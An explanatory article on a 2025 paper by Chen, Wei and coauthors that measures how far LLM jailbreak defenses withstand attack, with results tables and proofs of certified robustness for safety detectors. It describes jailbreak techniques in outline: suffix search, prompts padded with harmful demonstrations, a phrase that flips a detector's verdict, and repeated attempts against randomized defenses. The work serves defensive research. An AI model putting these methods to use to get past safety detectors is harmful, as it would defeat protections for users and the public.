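# Huanran Chen, Zeming Wei and coauthors on the worst-case robustness of large language models

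## What is worst-case robustness, and what did the paper set out to measure?

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Chen, Dong and colleagues, is a paper on how well large language models, and the defenses that developers build around them, withstand inputs designed to make them fail. The usual way to test a defense is to try attacks on it and count how many succeed. Chen and colleagues ask the harder question of whether any input within stated limits would defeat the defended system, even one that nobody has found. They use attacks to set an upper bound on a defense's robustness and mathematical proofs to set a lower bound.

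### Jailbreaks and the defenses against them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and one vocabulary used in the paper has 50,257. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model produce the forbidden content anyway.

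People write some jailbreaks by hand, sometimes using psychological pressure or hiding the request in a cipher. Computer programs search for others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that a program can append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and keep changing those tokens until the model complies. Most such programs try to make the reply open with "sure", because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. Chen and colleagues concentrate on search attacks because, unlike handwritten persuasion, these have an exact mathematical form.

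Defenses take several forms. A filter can reject prompts that contain improbable strings of text. A developer can wrap the user's request in a reminder to behave responsibly. A safety detector is a model that labels a request harmful or safe before the chat model answers. It typically gives a score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold for counting a request as harmful.

A filter or reminder of this sort is a deterministic defense, meaning it treats the same input the same way every time. This helps an attacker, who can try a string, observe the result and adjust. A randomized defense (Chen and colleagues write "stochastic") alters the input at random before passing it to the model or detector, for example by blanking out some tokens or swapping them for others, so a finely tuned suffix rarely arrives intact.

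### A statement about every input in a set

The idea of worst-case robustness comes from image recognition, where researchers found more than a decade ago that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. They call such an input an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues define worst-case robustness by whether adversarial examples exist "within a specified neighborhood of normal examples". For text, the neighborhood might be every version of a prompt with at most two tokens changed, or with up to twenty tokens added at the end.

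In symbols, let x be a prompt, let D(x, x′) be the distance between x and an altered version x′ (say, the number of tokens that differ), and let d be the largest distance the attacker may go. The system is robust at x if it withstands every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ d. Over a collection of test prompts, worst-case robustness is then a simple proportion:

R(d) = (number of prompts at which the system withstands every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ d) ÷ (number of prompts)

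Worst-case robustness is hard to measure because it concerns every allowed change to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a ten-token prompt has about 114 billion versions that differ from it in exactly two places, and there are roughly 10^94 possible twenty-token suffixes. Nobody can run a model on all of them. Verifying a neural network exactly is also NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method for it is known.

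A robustness figure also means little without a stated set of inputs. As d grows, the set includes more inputs, so R(d) either stays the same or falls. If d is too large, the measurement stops making sense, because a prompt with all its tokens replaced is a different prompt, and perhaps a harmless one.

The same input may get past a randomized defense on one run and fail on the next, so a single run shows little about how robust the defense is. Chen, Wei and coauthors therefore check whether the average outcome over all the defense's random alterations meets a chosen threshold.

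All this differs from a score against known attacks, which depends on who is attacking and with what information. A black-box attacker has only limited access to the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the defense. If each of them did as well as their access permits, the scores would fall in a fixed order:

worst-case robustness ≤ white-box robustness ≤ black-box robustness

A white-box attacker who uses the extra knowledge well does at least as well as a black-box attacker, though in practice a poor white-box search may do worse than a good black-box one. Neither can do better than the most damaging input in the set. A defense can therefore score well against black-box attackers and still have a worst-case robustness near zero, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues found for the deterministic defenses they tested.

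### Bounds from above and below

One successful attack is enough to show that a prompt is not robust, because anyone can check the damaging input it found. A failed attack doesn't prove that the prompt is robust, since a damaging input may exist that one search method didn't find in the time allowed.

Past work on image recognition gives good reason to take this seriously. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a paper on bypassing ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The following year, they and Anish Athalye described defenses that had given "a false sense of security" because they obstructed the attacker's search without removing the weakness. Randomness in a language-model defense can have the same effect. In tests that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025, their automated search, allowed twenty extra tokens, mostly failed against randomized defenses, but a person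 could change a detector's verdict from harmful to safe by adding the words "do not answer this question".

Only a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It establishes that no input in the stated set can push the system past its threshold, however an attacker finds it. The proof uses the known pattern of the random alterations to avoid trying every input. A missing certificate is as inconclusive as a failed attack, because the prompt may be fragile or the proof method may be too weak to show that it is robust.

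Suppose a researcher tests a defense on 100 harmful prompts, using the same set of permitted changes throughout. Attacks break the defense on 30 prompts, and proofs certify that another 20 are safe against every permitted change. The remaining 50 are undecided because no attack has succeeded and no proof has been found. Worst-case robustness is therefore at least 20%, the share proven safe, and at most 70%, since 30 prompts have already failed.

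Later work can only tighten that range. If a stronger attack breaks 10 of the undecided prompts, the upper bound drops to 60%. If a better proof certifies 15 others, the lower bound rises to 35%. The defense itself is unchanged in either case. Chen and colleagues object to judging a randomized defense by attacks alone because attacks give only an upper bound. If that bound is 80%, the true value could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

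The two bounds give a valid range only if they concern the same system, the same set of inputs and the same definition of failure. The invented example meets that condition, but the paper's own measurements do not fully meet it. For the upper bound, Chen, Wei and coauthors add twenty-token suffixes to 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of such requests, and count how often a defended chat model still refuses. They test Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. For the lower bound, they certify safety detectors, including one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and report how many tokens an attacker may replace before the guarantee no longer holds. The main result is an average of 2.02 tokens. The paper therefore bounds robustness from above and below, but its tables contain no single percentage range like the 20%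 to 70% above.

### Why study inputs that nobody may ever find?

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for studying the worst case, both taken from earlier advice by Carlini and others on how to evaluate robustness. One is that it gives a strong guarantee. No real adversary can do more than the worst case, so a system that withstands it is safe against all of them, including people with better methods than exist today. Defenders usually have to commit to a design before they know what attackers will try, and the guarantee doesn't depend on guessing right. But it covers only the set of changes it considers, so a proof about replacing two tokens doesn't protect against an attacker who writes three new paragraphs.

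The other reason to study the worst case would apply even if no real attacker ever reached it. A network's score against an attack depends partly on that attack's strengths and weaknesses, but whether a damaging input exists within two token changes depends only on the network. Researchers can therefore learn something from the worst case about how neural networks work internally that they couldn't learn from a ranking of attacks.

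Worst-case robustness may matter little to a developer protecting a product, and Chen, Wei and coauthors partly agreed. In the 2025 versions of the paper, they wrote that it "is not the focus of practical applications". Real attackers seldom know the whole system, and a string tuned against one model often fails on an identical model with a different system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. The researchers also called the simple deterministic defenses the most practical ones currently available, despite their near-zero worst-case robustness. Both judgments can hold as long as attackers don't know the details of the system. A developer who publishes the model's weights, or whose defense leaks, loses that protection.

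### Authors and versions

Huanran Chen, Yinpeng Dong, Zeming Wei, Hang Su and Jun Zhu first released the paper on January 31, 2025. Wei is at Peking University, and the other four are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chen, Dong and Zhu also list the company RealAI as an affiliation. Chen is the first author, which in this field usually means having done most of the work, so the paper is best read as Chen's project with Wei as a coauthor.

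The paper still fits Wei's stated research interests, which include adversarial robustness, generative safety and the study of what happens inside models. Its reference list shows that Wei had coauthored two of the four deterministic defenses it tests: one that puts sample exchanges into the prompt to demonstrate refusal, and one that adds protective text found by optimization. Wei also worked on three of the six attacks, including the one the paper introduces. The poor results for deterministic defenses therefore apply partly to Wei's own earlier work, which makes it hard to suspect that the team chose easy targets.

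Chen and colleagues posted the second, third and fourth versions on May 8, June 3 and October 8, 2025. A substantially revised version followed in 2026, with Yao Huang added as an author.

The paper's purpose changed between versions. The January 2025 version proposed a new defense, DiffTextPure, modeled on a technique for cleaning up manipulated images. It adds random noise to a prompt by masking or replacing tokens, has a second model reconstruct the text, and passes the result to the protected model, which needs no retraining. The noise is meant to destroy an attacker's suffix while leaving enough of the request for the second model to restore it.

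By October 2025 the abstract no longer mentioned DiffTextPure and presented the work as a study of upper and lower bounds. The authors had added a disclaimer that their goal was "not to propose a new method" or to claim superiority over earlier ones. They made only three claims: that most existing defenses have 0% worst-case robustness, that it is possible to prove a lower bound for any randomized defense, and that one of the two noise rules they analyze gives guarantees at least as strong as the other's under equal conditions.

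In the 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues continue in this direction, describing the work as an attempt to improve how people evaluate defenses by separating what attacks show from what proofs show. They keep DiffTextPure in an appendix as one application of the theory. In 2025 they had presented their proof technique as filling a gap, saying that earlier methods handled only particular kinds of noise. They now credit Guang-He Lee and colleagues (2019) and Aleksandar Bojchevski and colleagues (2020) with the foundation, and describe their own contribution as reformulating it and applying it to safety detectors for language models. The guarantees are also narrower. The October abstract claimed to bound the robustness of "all stochastic defenses", whereas the certificates in the revision apply only to the particular detector, noise rule, threshold and type of attack for which they were computed.

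## How well do existing defenses hold up against an attacker who knows them?

Chen, Wei and coauthors tested four deterministic and three randomized defenses. The deterministic ones stopped most attacks when the attacker didn't know a defense was there, but almost none when the attacker did. The randomized ones scored well even against an attacker who knew about them, but those scores may be far too high.

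### Four defenses that treat every prompt the same way

The simplest of the deterministic defenses is a perplexity filter, which Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed in 2023. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a single measure of how surprising a text of n tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

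A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a set value. Ordinary English scores low and the jumbled strings that search programs produce score high, so the filter blocks those strings but doesn't stop a jailbreak written in fluent prose. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested such a filter on Vicuna-7B in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*. The success rate of one suffix attack fell from 92% to 0%, but four other attacks succeeded exactly as often as before.

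A self-reminder is an instruction in the system prompt to answer responsibly. In the same tests, it cut the average success rate of five attacks on Llama-2-7B from 32.6% to 1.4% but made no difference on Vicuna-7B.

Wei helped develop the other two defenses. Wei, Wang and colleagues proposed in-context defense (ICD) in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). ICD puts one or two sample exchanges before the user's message, each consisting of a harmful request and a refusal. It relies on a language model's tendency to continue a pattern, and it increases computation by at most about 2%.

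They also offered a theory of why so few examples are enough. It treats the model's output as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. A refusal is much more probable under the safe distribution, so each sample refusal shifts the balance that way. Suppose the two distributions differ by at least Δ in the log probability they give to a typical reply. Then k safe examples bring the expected harmfulness of the next reply within ε of the safe distribution's level if

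k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

Safety training makes λ small, so the middle term of the formula almost vanishes. For an attacker who fills the prompt with harmful examples, the middle term is instead ln(1/λ), which is large when λ is small. With λ at 1% and ε at 0.05, the defender needs about 3.7/Δ examples and the attacker about 8.3/Δ. But the theorem assumes that the two distributions stay well separated for every malicious request it covers, and an attacker who searches for a suffix with the examples already in place may find one that violates this assumption.

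In prompt adversarial tuning (PAT), of which Wei is one of four authors, a program writes the protective text. It alternates between updating an attack string that pushes the model to comply and updating a 15-token guard prefix that pushes it to refuse anyway. The prefix minimizes a weighted sum:

α × L(ordinary answers) + (1 − α) × L(refusals)

L is the negative log probability of the desired reply, and the first term keeps the prefix from making the model refuse everything. Mo and colleagues trained the prefix on 25 harmful requests and 100 ordinary questions that people had asked Bing. It reduced the average success rate of five attacks on Vicuna-7B from 70.8% to 1.8%, with no drop in the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality.

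### Three defenses that add noise

Masking has probability β of replacing each token with a blank marker, and uniform replacement has the same probability of swapping it for a different random token. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.25 in the attack tests. As in DiffTextPure, a second model then reconstructs the prompt. A twenty-token suffix gets through the noise unaltered only about 0.3% of the time (0.75^20), and the second model is very unlikely to restore a nonsensical string.

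SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, randomly changes characters instead of whole tokens. This can make the model's answers worse for ordinary users. Mo and colleagues found that it lowered Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score from 6.55 to 4.55, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 51.2 to 39.3.

### Fifty requests and a list of refusal phrases

To save computing, Chen and colleagues used a random sample of 50 requests from the roughly 500 in AdvBench, so one request changes a result by two percentage points. They ran the attacks on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are old by 2026, and tested no current frontier model. White-box tests require access to a model's inner workings, which rules out most commercial systems.

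Robustness in these tests is the share of replies that contain at least one phrase from a fixed list of refusals. Anyone can reproduce the count, but it doesn't measure harm. A reply that apologizes and then gives the instructions counts as a refusal, while a rambling or useless reply with no apology counts as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that such matching "may not be fully reliable". In their own study, they added a language model as a second judge, and a person decided when the two disagreed.

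### The same defenses against two attackers

In the black-box tests, the attacker prepares a prompt against the undefended chat model, and the researchers then try it on the defended one. The attacker may know the chat model in full detail but knows nothing about the defense and can't adapt to it. The score therefore mostly shows whether an attack built for one system also works on a slightly different one. In the white-box test, Chen and colleagues aimed their own search attack at the complete defended system.

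On Llama-3-8B the two tests gave these results for the deterministic defenses:

| Defense | Black-box, lowest score over six attacks | Black-box, highest score | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| ICD | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| PAT | 96% | 100% | 0% |

The white-box figures for the other two models are also 0%, except that PAT on Llama-2-7B scored 2%, or one request out of 50.

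The black-box scores should be discounted somewhat, even as a measure of robustness to black-box attacks. Llama-3-8B with no defense already refused 84% and 86% of the requests under two of the six attacks, so not all of the robustness there comes from the defenses. On Vicuna-7B, which is easier to attack, the perplexity filter scored only 24% against one attack and the self-reminder 26% against another.

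The white-box results of 0% are much less open to interpretation. If the replies without a refusal phrase really were harmful, neither a later attack nor a proof can change them. But the sample is only fifty requests, so even if none of them withstands an attack, up to about 6% of the whole collection could, at the 95% confidence level.

Chen and colleagues did not find the collapse surprising. Protective text lengthens the input but leaves the network just as sensitive to small changes in it. An attacker who knows how a filter scores prompts can, in principle, search for one that passes. They think current adversarial training for language models, including PAT, is too short to improve worst-case robustness, though it improves average robustness.

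ICD held up better when its inventors, Wei and colleagues, attacked it with full knowledge of the defense. With two sample refusals in place, the more successful of their two attacks on these models worked on 81% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 27% of requests to Llama-2-7B. In the later paper, ICD protected Llama-2-7B on none of the 50 requests. The two studies judged replies differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a better attack would produce this kind of drop in protection.

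As Chen and colleagues state, the deterministic defenses can still be useful in practice despite these results, which apply only to the defenses they tested. A defense's usefulness also depends on which attacks it faces and how often it blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through.

Mo and colleagues designed PAT for a setting they call grey-box, in which the attacker doesn't know key parts of the defense. They described white-box robustness as "an ideal goal rather than a practical one."

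### Where noise made a model easier to jailbreak

Masking and uniform replacement also did well against five of the six black-box attacks, scoring at least 86% on every model. The exception was an attack that Wei and colleagues had introduced alongside ICD. It reverses ICD's approach by filling the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

Against these harmful demonstrations, undefended Vicuna-7B refused 66% of the time. Its refusal rate fell to 30% with masking, 16% with uniform replacement and 50% with the self-reminder, but rose to 82% with either ICD or PAT. Llama-3-8B's rate fell less, from 86% undefended to 69% with masking and 73% with uniform replacement. (The last two figures are impossible for 50 requests with one reply each, so they presumably rest on a different count.) Llama-2-7B refused every time, with or without a defense.

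The likely reason is that noise easily disrupts a suffix found by search, which depends on its exact tokens. A series of examples in plain language is long and repetitive, so a reader can follow it with a quarter of the words missing. In 2025 Chen and colleagues suggested that the reconstruction step also rewords such prompts in a way that makes the harmful request harder to recognize.

Counting refusal phrases may exaggerate the damage, however. In one example from the January 2025 version, reconstruction changed a request about how to "hack into" a company network into one about how to "log into" it, and the model answered. The researchers rightly presented this as a success for the defense, but a judge that checks only for refusal phrases would record it as a jailbreak. It is unclear how much of the drop on Vicuna-7B comes from harmless answers like this one, because the scores don't separate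 them from harmful ones.

### Why randomness can make a defense look stronger than it is

The three randomized defenses scored between 62% and 88% against the white-box attack, while other defenses scored 0%. Chen and colleagues treat the higher figures only as a loose upper bound on worst-case robustness.

A search attack improves a prompt by making small changes and keeping the ones that help. If the defense is deterministic, one run of each version is enough to compare them, but a randomized defense makes it hard to tell a real improvement from luck. If a change raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%, detecting that difference reliably takes nearly 4,000 runs of each version, and a search has to make thousands of such comparisons. This makes damaging inputs impractical to find by search, though they may all still exist.

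That is roughly what happened in the experiments. Against defenses with a lot of randomness, the attack had not settled on a stable solution after 1,000 steps. Noise does destroy many suffixes, so some of the measured robustness may be real, but the test can't measure how much.

The white-box test also can't rank the randomized defenses. Masking scored higher than SmoothLLM, but Chen and colleagues think this is more plausibly because masking adds more randomness, which hinders the attacker's search, than because it protects better. By this measure, a developer could improve a defense's score just by making it noisier.

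As evidence that the true figure for masking is far lower, Chen and colleagues point to the safety detector whose verdict a person reversed by adding "do not answer this question". This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 62% to 88% figures come from chat models' refusals, not from a detector. It's also debatable whether the detector made a mistake, since they say elsewhere in the paper that a harmful question followed by an instruction not to answer it may reasonably count as benign.

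A score based on single replies also understates the risk from repeated attempts. If a prompt gets past a randomized defense on only 5% of runs, a single test will usually count it as a failed attack. But someone who can submit it 50 times, with fresh noise each time, has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

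## How can a defense be proved to resist every small change to a prompt?

Attacks can't measure how robust a randomized defense is, so Chen and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which averages a detector's verdicts over many randomly altered copies of a prompt. Changing a few tokens may flip a single verdict, but it can shift the average only by a limited amount, because the original prompt and the attacked one often produce the same altered copies.

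The technique comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classified many copies of a picture, each with random Gaussian noise added, and took the most common label. Two earlier groups had proved smaller guarantees for this procedure, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest guarantee possible from the classifier's vote shares alone. Chen, Wei and coauthors wanted the equivalent for text, where noise replaces whole tokens.

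### The smoothed detector

Let f be a safety detector that scores a text between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful), and let p(z|x) be the probability that the noise turns prompt x into text z. The smoothed detector g gives the average score over all noisy texts:

g(x) = E[f(z)] = Σ f(z) × p(z|x)

If a second model reconstructs the text before the detector processes it, as in DiffTextPure, f includes that step. The smoothed detector flags a prompt when g(x) is at least the detection threshold, τ.

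For a harmful prompt x, the clean value p_A is g(x) before any attack. If the detector labels 995 of every 1,000 noisy copies harmful, p_A is 0.995. An attacker substitutes up to d tokens to produce x_adv, trying to push g(x_adv) below τ. To certify the prompt, Chen and colleagues need the lowest value g(x_adv) could take over all such substitutions. If that value is at least τ, no such attack gets past the smoothed detector. The certified radius is the largest d for which this holds.

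There are too many noisy texts to compute p_A exactly, so Chen and colleagues run the detector on a million of them and use a 99% lower confidence limit in place of p_A. The substitution is valid because the bound never rises when p_A falls, so an underestimate can only weaken the certificate. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty.

### Why certify a detector and not the chat model?

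The same mathematics applies to a chat model's replies, with f(z) equal to 1 when the reply to z is safe and g(x) equal to the probability of a safe reply. But a guarantee that the model answers safely at least 5% of the time is of little use, so τ would have to be high, and the proofs available for text can't reach high values.

Chen and colleagues also considered certifying that a reply doesn't begin with "sure". They would set τ at 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size in tokens, so τ would again be very close to 1. An attacker could also aim for a different opening.

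A detector can use a very low threshold if harmless prompts almost never trigger it. After tests on harmless prompts, Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one harmful verdict per 22,000 noisy copies. They call certifying detectors "an ad hoc workaround" for the weakness of the bound. The guarantee covers whether the detector flags a request, not what the chat model writes.

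### Assume the worst detector

A detector built on a large language model is too complicated to analyze directly, so the proof uses only p_A, the detector's average score over the noisy copies of x. The proof covers every function f′ that scores texts between 0 and 1 and has this same average. One of these functions has the lowest average over the noisy copies of x_adv. The detector's average over those copies can't be lower, because the detector is also one of these functions.

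Other guarantees rely on assumptions about the attacks. The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumed that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two kinds of attack and found that success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. It proposes instead to allow a small chance that the attack still works. Chen and colleagues' certificates need no such assumption, and each applies to a single prompt.

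Finding the worst function looks hopeless, because there are infinitely many candidates. Chen and colleagues turn it into a packing problem. Each noisy text z is an item with a weight, p(z|x), and a cost, p(z|x_adv). The score f′(z) is the fraction of the item that goes into the bag. The task is to pack a total weight of exactly p_A as cheaply as possible:

minimize Σ f′(z) × p(z|x_adv), subject to Σ f′(z) × p(z|x) = p_A and 0 ≤ f′(z) ≤ 1

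This is the fractional knapsack problem, which a simple greedy method solves. The method sorts the texts by the ratio p(z|x_adv) ÷ p(z|x) and packs those with the lowest ratio first until their total weight, the sum of p(z|x), reaches p_A, taking only part of the last text if necessary. The lower bound on g(x_adv) is the sum of p(z|x_adv) over the packed texts, counting only the part taken of the last one.

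No other packing has a lower cost than the greedy one, because any packing that departs from the greedy order can be improved by a swap. Suppose a packing includes part of a text with ratio 3 and leaves out part of a text with ratio 0.2. Moving 0.01 of weight from the first text to the second keeps the total weight the same and cuts the cost by 0.01 × (3 − 0.2) = 0.028.

In detection, a text with a low ratio is much more likely to come from the original prompt than from the attacked one. The worst detector gives high scores to those texts and low scores to the ones the attacker is likely to produce, so the scores that make up its clean value add as little as possible to its value on the attacked prompt.

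This solves the problem for one attacked prompt, but the certificate has to cover all of them. Both noise rules treat all positions the same way and all tokens the same way. Two attacks that change the same number of tokens therefore give the same list of weights and costs, apart from the labels, so one calculation covers every attack with exactly d substitutions. Attacks with fewer substitutions have bounds at least as high.

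A real detector doesn't have this symmetry. Replacing "bomb" in a request for bomb-making instructions usually matters more than replacing "the". The proof can't use that difference, because p_A contains no information about which words matter.

### The best possible bound, given one number

The greedy method also constructs a function whose clean value is p_A and whose average on x_adv equals the bound. Someone who knows only p_A can't rule out that the detector is this function, so no proof based on p_A alone can give a stronger bound. This is what Cohen and colleagues meant when they called their guarantee tight.

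A tight bound may still be far below the robustness of a particular network. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, measured this gap on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where they could try every possible change of one or two pixels. With one pixel changed, their certificates covered 92.1% of the images, while the exhaustive search showed that 95.4% were robust. With two pixels changed, the certificates covered 77.4%, though 92.6% were robust.

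Narrowing that gap requires more information about the detector. Chen and colleagues suggest either measuring its average score at several reference prompts, which would rule out many of the strangest functions, or using a proven limit on how quickly its score can change. But with several measurements, this would no longer be a simple knapsack problem, and the greedy method might not solve it.

### The masking kernel

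Chen and colleagues call a noise rule a kernel. The masking kernel blanks out each token independently with probability β.

Suppose an attacker has changed d tokens. A noisy copy of the original prompt falls into one of two groups:

- At least one original token survives at the changed positions. The attacked prompt can never produce this text, so its cost is zero. These texts have a total weight of 1 − β^d.
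- The noise has blanked out all d changed positions. Both prompts produce this text with the same probability, so its cost equals its weight. These texts have a total weight of β^d.

The greedy method packs the free texts first. If p_A is no more than 1 − β^d, they fill the bag and the bound is zero. Otherwise the rest of the weight comes from the texts that both prompts can produce, which gives

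g(x_adv) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1 and p_A = 0.995, the bound falls quickly:

| Tokens substituted (d) | Weight of the free texts | Lower bound on g(x_adv) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0 |

At τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the certified radius is 2 because the bound is high enough for one and two substitutions but not for three.

A more typical threshold of 0.5 would make certification impossible. Even for a single substitution, p_A would have to be at least 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, but p_A is an average of scores between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1.

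In general, the masking kernel certifies d substitutions when 1 − p_A ≤ β^d − τ. At β = 0.1, the detector must miss roughly ten times fewer noisy copies for each additional token certified. A p_A of 0.99 gives a radius of 1, 0.999 gives 2 and 0.9999 gives 3. Even a perfect detector, with p_A = 1, has a limit, because β^d must still be at least τ. At the paper's threshold, the radius can't exceed 4 with β = 0.1 or 7 with β = 0.25. Stronger noise raises this limit, but it also masks more of the request, which tends to lower p_A.

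Images are much more forgiving. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an attack that moves the image a distance d, the bound of Cohen and colleagues is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p_A at only 0.6 and τ at 0.5, this still certifies every change smaller than about 0.25σ. Noisy versions of two similar pictures overlap heavily. Masked versions of two prompts overlap only when every changed token is blank, which for three tokens at β = 0.1 happens once in a thousand copies.

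### The uniform kernel

The uniform kernel swaps tokens instead of blanking them out, and each possible replacement has probability α = β ÷ (|V| − 1). Any prompt therefore has a nonzero probability of turning into any text of the same length.

There are far too many texts to sort one by one. Only the d changed positions matter, though, because the noise acts in the same way on the rest of both prompts. At those positions, let i be the number of tokens in the noisy text that differ from the original prompt and j the number that differ from the attacked one. All texts with the same i and j have the same ratio of cost to weight:

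ratio = (α ÷ (1 − β))^(j − i)

Their combined weight comes from counting the ways to arrange such a text:

weight(i, j) = C(d, i) × C(i, d − j) × (|V| − 2)^(i + j − d) × α^i × (1 − β)^(d − i)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The two factors count the ways to choose the positions that match the original prompt and those that match the attacked one. The power of |V| − 2 counts the possible choices of tokens at positions that match neither. For two substitutions, this reduces the problem to six groups.

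The smallest example has one substitution and a vocabulary of three tokens. The original token is A, the attacker's token is B and the remaining one is C. With β = 0.3, a token stays the same with probability 0.7 and changes to each of the other two with probability 0.15. Suppose p_A is 0.9.

| Token in the noisy text | (i, j) | Weight | Cost | Ratio | Weight packed | Cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
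| A, the original | (0, 1) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| C, neither | (1, 1) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B, the attacker's | (1, 0) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 4.67 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The lower bound is about 0.53. The masking kernel, with the same β and p_A, gives 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20.

The difference comes mainly from B, the attacker's token. Under masking, the original prompt never produces a text containing B, so the worst detector can score all such texts as safe without lowering p_A. Under uniform noise, B sometimes appears by chance in copies of the original prompt. A detector with a clean value of 0.9 can't score all of those texts as safe, and they are the ones the attacked prompt produces most often.

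### Uniform noise is never worse, at equal p_A

Chen and colleagues prove in general that, for the same p_A, τ and β, the certified radius of the uniform kernel is at least as large as that of the masking kernel, provided that β ≤ 1 − 1/|V|. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that condition allows any β up to about 0.99998.

Their proof converts masking noise into uniform noise by filling each blank in a masked text with a token drawn at random from the vocabulary and occasionally redrawing a surviving token. At the right redraw rate, the result has the same distribution as text with uniform noise. The condition on β keeps that rate from exceeding 100%. Any combination of clean and attacked averages that a detector can have under uniform noise is therefore also possible under masking, for a function that includes this extra randomness. The search for the worst function under masking covers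 all those cases, so its minimum can't be higher than the minimum under uniform noise.

The advantage shrinks toward zero as the vocabulary grows. In the example above, replacing the three-token vocabulary with one of 50,257 tokens lowers the uniform bound from 0.53 to about 0.200006. The attacker's token then appears by chance in only about six of every million copies, so the worst detector can ignore it with almost no penalty.

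Chen and colleagues found a case where the kernels still differ at this vocabulary size. With β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.93754, the uniform kernel certifies two substitutions and the masking kernel only one. But the masking bound for two substitutions is 0.00004, just under the threshold of 0.000046, and the uniform bound is just over it. At the other values of p_A in the comparison, both kernels certified the same number of substitutions.

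In theory, the kernels give completely different results when the clean value is exactly 1. Under uniform noise, that value would mean the detector scores every possible text as harmful, so the certified radius would be unlimited but the detector would be useless. Sampling can't establish a value of exactly 1, because even if the detector misses none of a million copies, its miss rate could still be as high as 4.6 in a million. At β = 0.1 and one substitution, the attacker's token appears by chance in only about two of a million copies, so the detector might miss every copy that contains it.

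The theorem also doesn't determine which kernel a developer should use, because it assumes that both give the same p_A. Random replacements are harder to repair than blank markers, because the reader must first work out which words are wrong. A detector may therefore have a lower p_A under uniform noise, which can outweigh that kernel's small theoretical advantage.

### What was already known

Most of this method predates the paper. Lee and colleagues had already searched for the worst function with a given clean value, sorted outcomes by their likelihood ratio and applied the result to uniform noise on discrete data. But their grouping depended on the length of the input. For large photographs, the calculation took about four days for each noise level and radius, though they had to do it only once.

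Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, removed most of that computation. They wrote the search as a linear program that a greedy method can solve, and noticed that only the positions where the two inputs differ affect the answer. For uniform noise and d changes, this leaves 2d + 1 distinct ratios, regardless of the input's length or the number of categories. They developed the method mainly for graphs, such as networks of scientific papers, but noted that it also applies to text.

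Chen and colleagues adapt this work to safety detectors, using a tiny threshold instead of the usual majority vote. They also derive the formula for independent masking and prove the comparison between the kernels, including the effect of vocabulary size. Their general method reproduces the Gaussian formula of Cohen and colleagues. These extensions are useful, but the central argument had already been made by 2020.

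### Detectors that answer only yes or no

The fractional method allows the worst-case detector to give a text a score such as 0.33. If the real detector outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", each text must go into the bag whole or stay out, which is the 0-1 knapsack problem. This restriction leaves fewer possible functions, so the bound is never lower than the fractional bound and may be higher.

In the three-token example, this raises the bound from 0.53 to 1. A yes-or-no detector with a clean value of at least 0.9 has to flag A, B and C, because leaving out any one of them lowers its clean value to 0.85 or less.

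For a real prompt, the gain would probably be much smaller. The greedy method splits at most one text, and packing that text whole would add no more than its cost. Long prompts have enormous numbers of noisy texts, most with very little probability.

The exact calculation is also impractical at that scale. Chen and colleagues give a dynamic program that goes through the texts one at a time and records the best way to reach each possible total weight. Both the number of texts and the number of totals can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so the researchers used the grouped fractional method for all the certificates they report.

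## How much robustness was proved, and what does it leave uncovered?

Using GPT-4o as the detector, Chen and colleagues certified harmful requests against an average of about two token substitutions. Most requests are certified against only one, and the average depends on an extremely low detection threshold.

### Fifty requests, a million copies each

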